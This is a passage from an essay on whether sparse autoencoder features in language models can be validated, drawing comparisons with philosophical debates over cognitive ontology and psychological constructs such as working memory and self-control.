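When Eisenberg and colleagues retested people, low agreement between a person's scores could mean either that the task was noisy or that the person had changed. Researchers comparing two SAEs can rule out a change in the model, because its weights stay fixed and both SAEs can be given exactly the same activations. The SAEs may still disagree because the activations can be divided in more than one way, for example if the activations lie on a circle that latents can divide at any point.

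Researchers can also intervene anywhere in a network at any time, as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes. For "short", they removed the part of one decoder direction that carried the first letter and left the rest in place. Psychologists cannot remove the verbal part of someone's working memory for a single question and then put it back.

Interventions can still give misleading results. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a brain region disrupted singing at once, while permanently damaging it caused only temporary problems. The brief silencing had also disturbed regions downstream, so its effect didn't isolate what the silenced region did. When researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components may make up for part of the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs.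 A small effect therefore doesn't prove that a latent is unimportant.

Barez and colleagues recommend three checks on a feature. Removing it should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the corresponding behaviour, and it shouldn't contain other concepts. Mechanistic Validity cautions that researchers running the second check often amplify a latent to five or ten times its usual strength, and that a large effect at that strength may reveal little about what the latent does in ordinary text.

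With these methods, SAE researchers can separately edit what two split latents share and what distinguishes them, and measure the effect of each edit. The battery studies had no equivalent, so the persistence of disputes about human constructs is a poor reason to expect that disputes about features can't be settled.

### Three views of cognitive categories

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) suggests that philosophy can help distinguish real obstacles from artefacts of how researchers explain things. Philosophers of cognitive science already face this problem with human capacities, and their main positions imply different ways of treating a feature that splits.

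Realists hold that at least some cognitive capacities are natural kinds, categories that exist in the world and not just in our descriptions of it. García, Salcedo-Gómez and Vázquez-del-Mercado (2024), in *Cognitive Capacities as Functional Natural Kinds*, identify a capacity by its main function and allow capacities to nest. On one account they discuss, working memory includes a phonological loop, which briefly holds sounds, and a separate component for images and locations. Their best argument is that a model of a mind's actual organisation should predict not only test scores but also what would happen if one of the mind's parts changed. Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Ontology*, similarly treats cognitive kinds as nodes in causal networks, without requiring them to match the categories of neuroscience.

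A sceptic can reply that this account assumes much of what is in dispute. García and colleagues assume that distinct capacities exist, and they leave it to the evidence whether any proposed capacity is one of them. They even accept that there might be no natural kinds among the proposed capacities, though they think this very unlikely. Their account explains what it would mean for working memory to be real, but it can't by itself show that working memory is real.

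If a base64 latent splits into latents for letters and digits, a realist would look for separate causes and effects. *Splitting Concepts*, a philosophical paper about concepts in general, similarly argues for dividing a kind when explaining different phenomena requires different mental representations that people process independently. If letters and digits met a comparable standard inside the model, the split would be real. The broader base64 category could be real too, since natural kinds can nest.

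Pluralists doubt that there is one correct list of cognitive capacities. In *Language and/or memory*, Piai, Madan and Francken (2025) ask whether retrieving a word and recalling an event belong to the same domain. Brain scans could show the same regions at work in both, while electrical recordings showed different kinds of activity. Whether the two share a mechanism would then depend on how much detail we include in describing it, and Piai and colleagues argue that no single level of abstraction is the correct one. They add that the list is harder to revise because one brain area can support several capacities and one capacity can depend on several areas.

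They also surveyed 89 people at a neuropsychology workshop. Most who answered thought neither overlapping brain activity nor joint impairment after brain damage was a good criterion for treating two kinds of retrieval as one domain. But disagreement among researchers may only mean the question is difficult. Pluralism also needs some limit, or it would have to accept any grouping. A pluralist can still say that some groupings are worse than others for a given purpose, as Beam and colleagues found when they tested the expert domains.

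On the pluralist view, the narrow and wide dictionaries can both be good descriptions of base64. Consistent with this view, Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a width that suits the task, and Barez and colleagues recommend presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features.

A whole can be real even if some of its divisions are arbitrary. *Interdisciplinary perspectives on the development, integration, and application of cognitive ontologies* (Hastings, Frishkoff and colleagues, 2014) adopts realism as a guiding principle but uses a system that allows "fiat" parts, which are useful but arbitrary divisions. Its example is the division between the central and peripheral nervous systems, which are physically continuous. The latents that cover the curve of character counts could also be fiat parts. The curve plays a real role in the model even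 if nothing in the count changes abruptly at 35 or 55 characters.

The third approach, which *How to build a cognitive ontology* proposes, starts by collecting the tasks researchers use to study a concept. The researcher then groups the tasks by several criteria, weighs the criteria for the purpose at hand, tests the result, and only then names the groups. In a hypothetical example, five working memory tasks form three groups when sorted by their history in the literature and two when sorted by experts' ratings of similarity. After weighing the criteria, the researcher ends with two groups, "working memory maintenance" and "working memory manipulation".

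The argument for this method is that researchers can observe a capacity only through tasks, so they should make their choice of tasks explicit. Grouping tasks also avoids both a separate concept for every task and a vague concept that covers too many. A realist can reply that a grouping is useful only if it extends to new tasks, and that some shared cause would explain why it does. The proposal's first answer is that a single right set of criteria would be incompatible with pluralism, but a realist has no reason to accept pluralism. Its second answer, that the brain doesn't supply neutral criteria, is stronger. The method is also unfinished, since the weighting and testing procedures are left to future research.

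This approach would group base64 characters according to what someone wants to explain or do. It would treat letters and digits as one group for detecting encoded files but separate them for predicting the next character. Unlike a realist, someone who takes this approach need not ask which grouping the model really has.

### From failed constructs to feature labels

People take labels for features and textbook constructs about human cognition from the same stock of everyday and scientific ideas, and in both cases a familiar name can hide a poor match with the data. But the failure of textbook constructs in humans does not show that labels for features must fail too.

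The premise is too strong, because the textbook constructs did badly on some tests but fairly well on others. Self-control had a branch among the survey measures, working memory had a factor in the brain maps, and most of those maps loaded on the expected expert domain.

Even if all the constructs had failed, that would not be evidence against features. A construct can fail in a battery because people's scores on its tests don't vary together, which has no bearing on whether a direction inside a language model carries the first letter of a word. Two categories can both come from human ideas, and one can still succeed where the other fails. Human concepts may suit language models fairly well, since the models learn from human text, but that also has to be tested. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) recommends starting with human capacities as a guide to what to look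 for, while allowing that research on models may eventually produce a different list.

A latent's label can also fail when the model still has the concept, as in the case of "short". And a label can correctly describe when a latent fires even if the model doesn't use the latent for anything related to the label.

A narrower caution does carry over from psychology, which is that having a name for something isn't evidence that it exists. Mechanistic Validity points out that it is circular to support a label with the same inputs that suggested it. Its claim that SAEs trained with different seeds agree poorly on most of the dictionary is too pessimistic for some GPT-2 dictionaries, but the point about circularity doesn't depend on that claim.

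The remedy resembles Eisenberg and colleagues' decision to include measures from outside self-regulation. A researcher who has labelled a latent "deception" should test it on lies that weren't used to choose the label, and on fiction and sarcasm, which also contain statements that aren't literally true. If the latent fires equally on all of them, "deception" is too narrow a label. If it fires only on lies, the researcher still has to test whether changing the latent's activation affects the model's honesty more than its tone or fluency.
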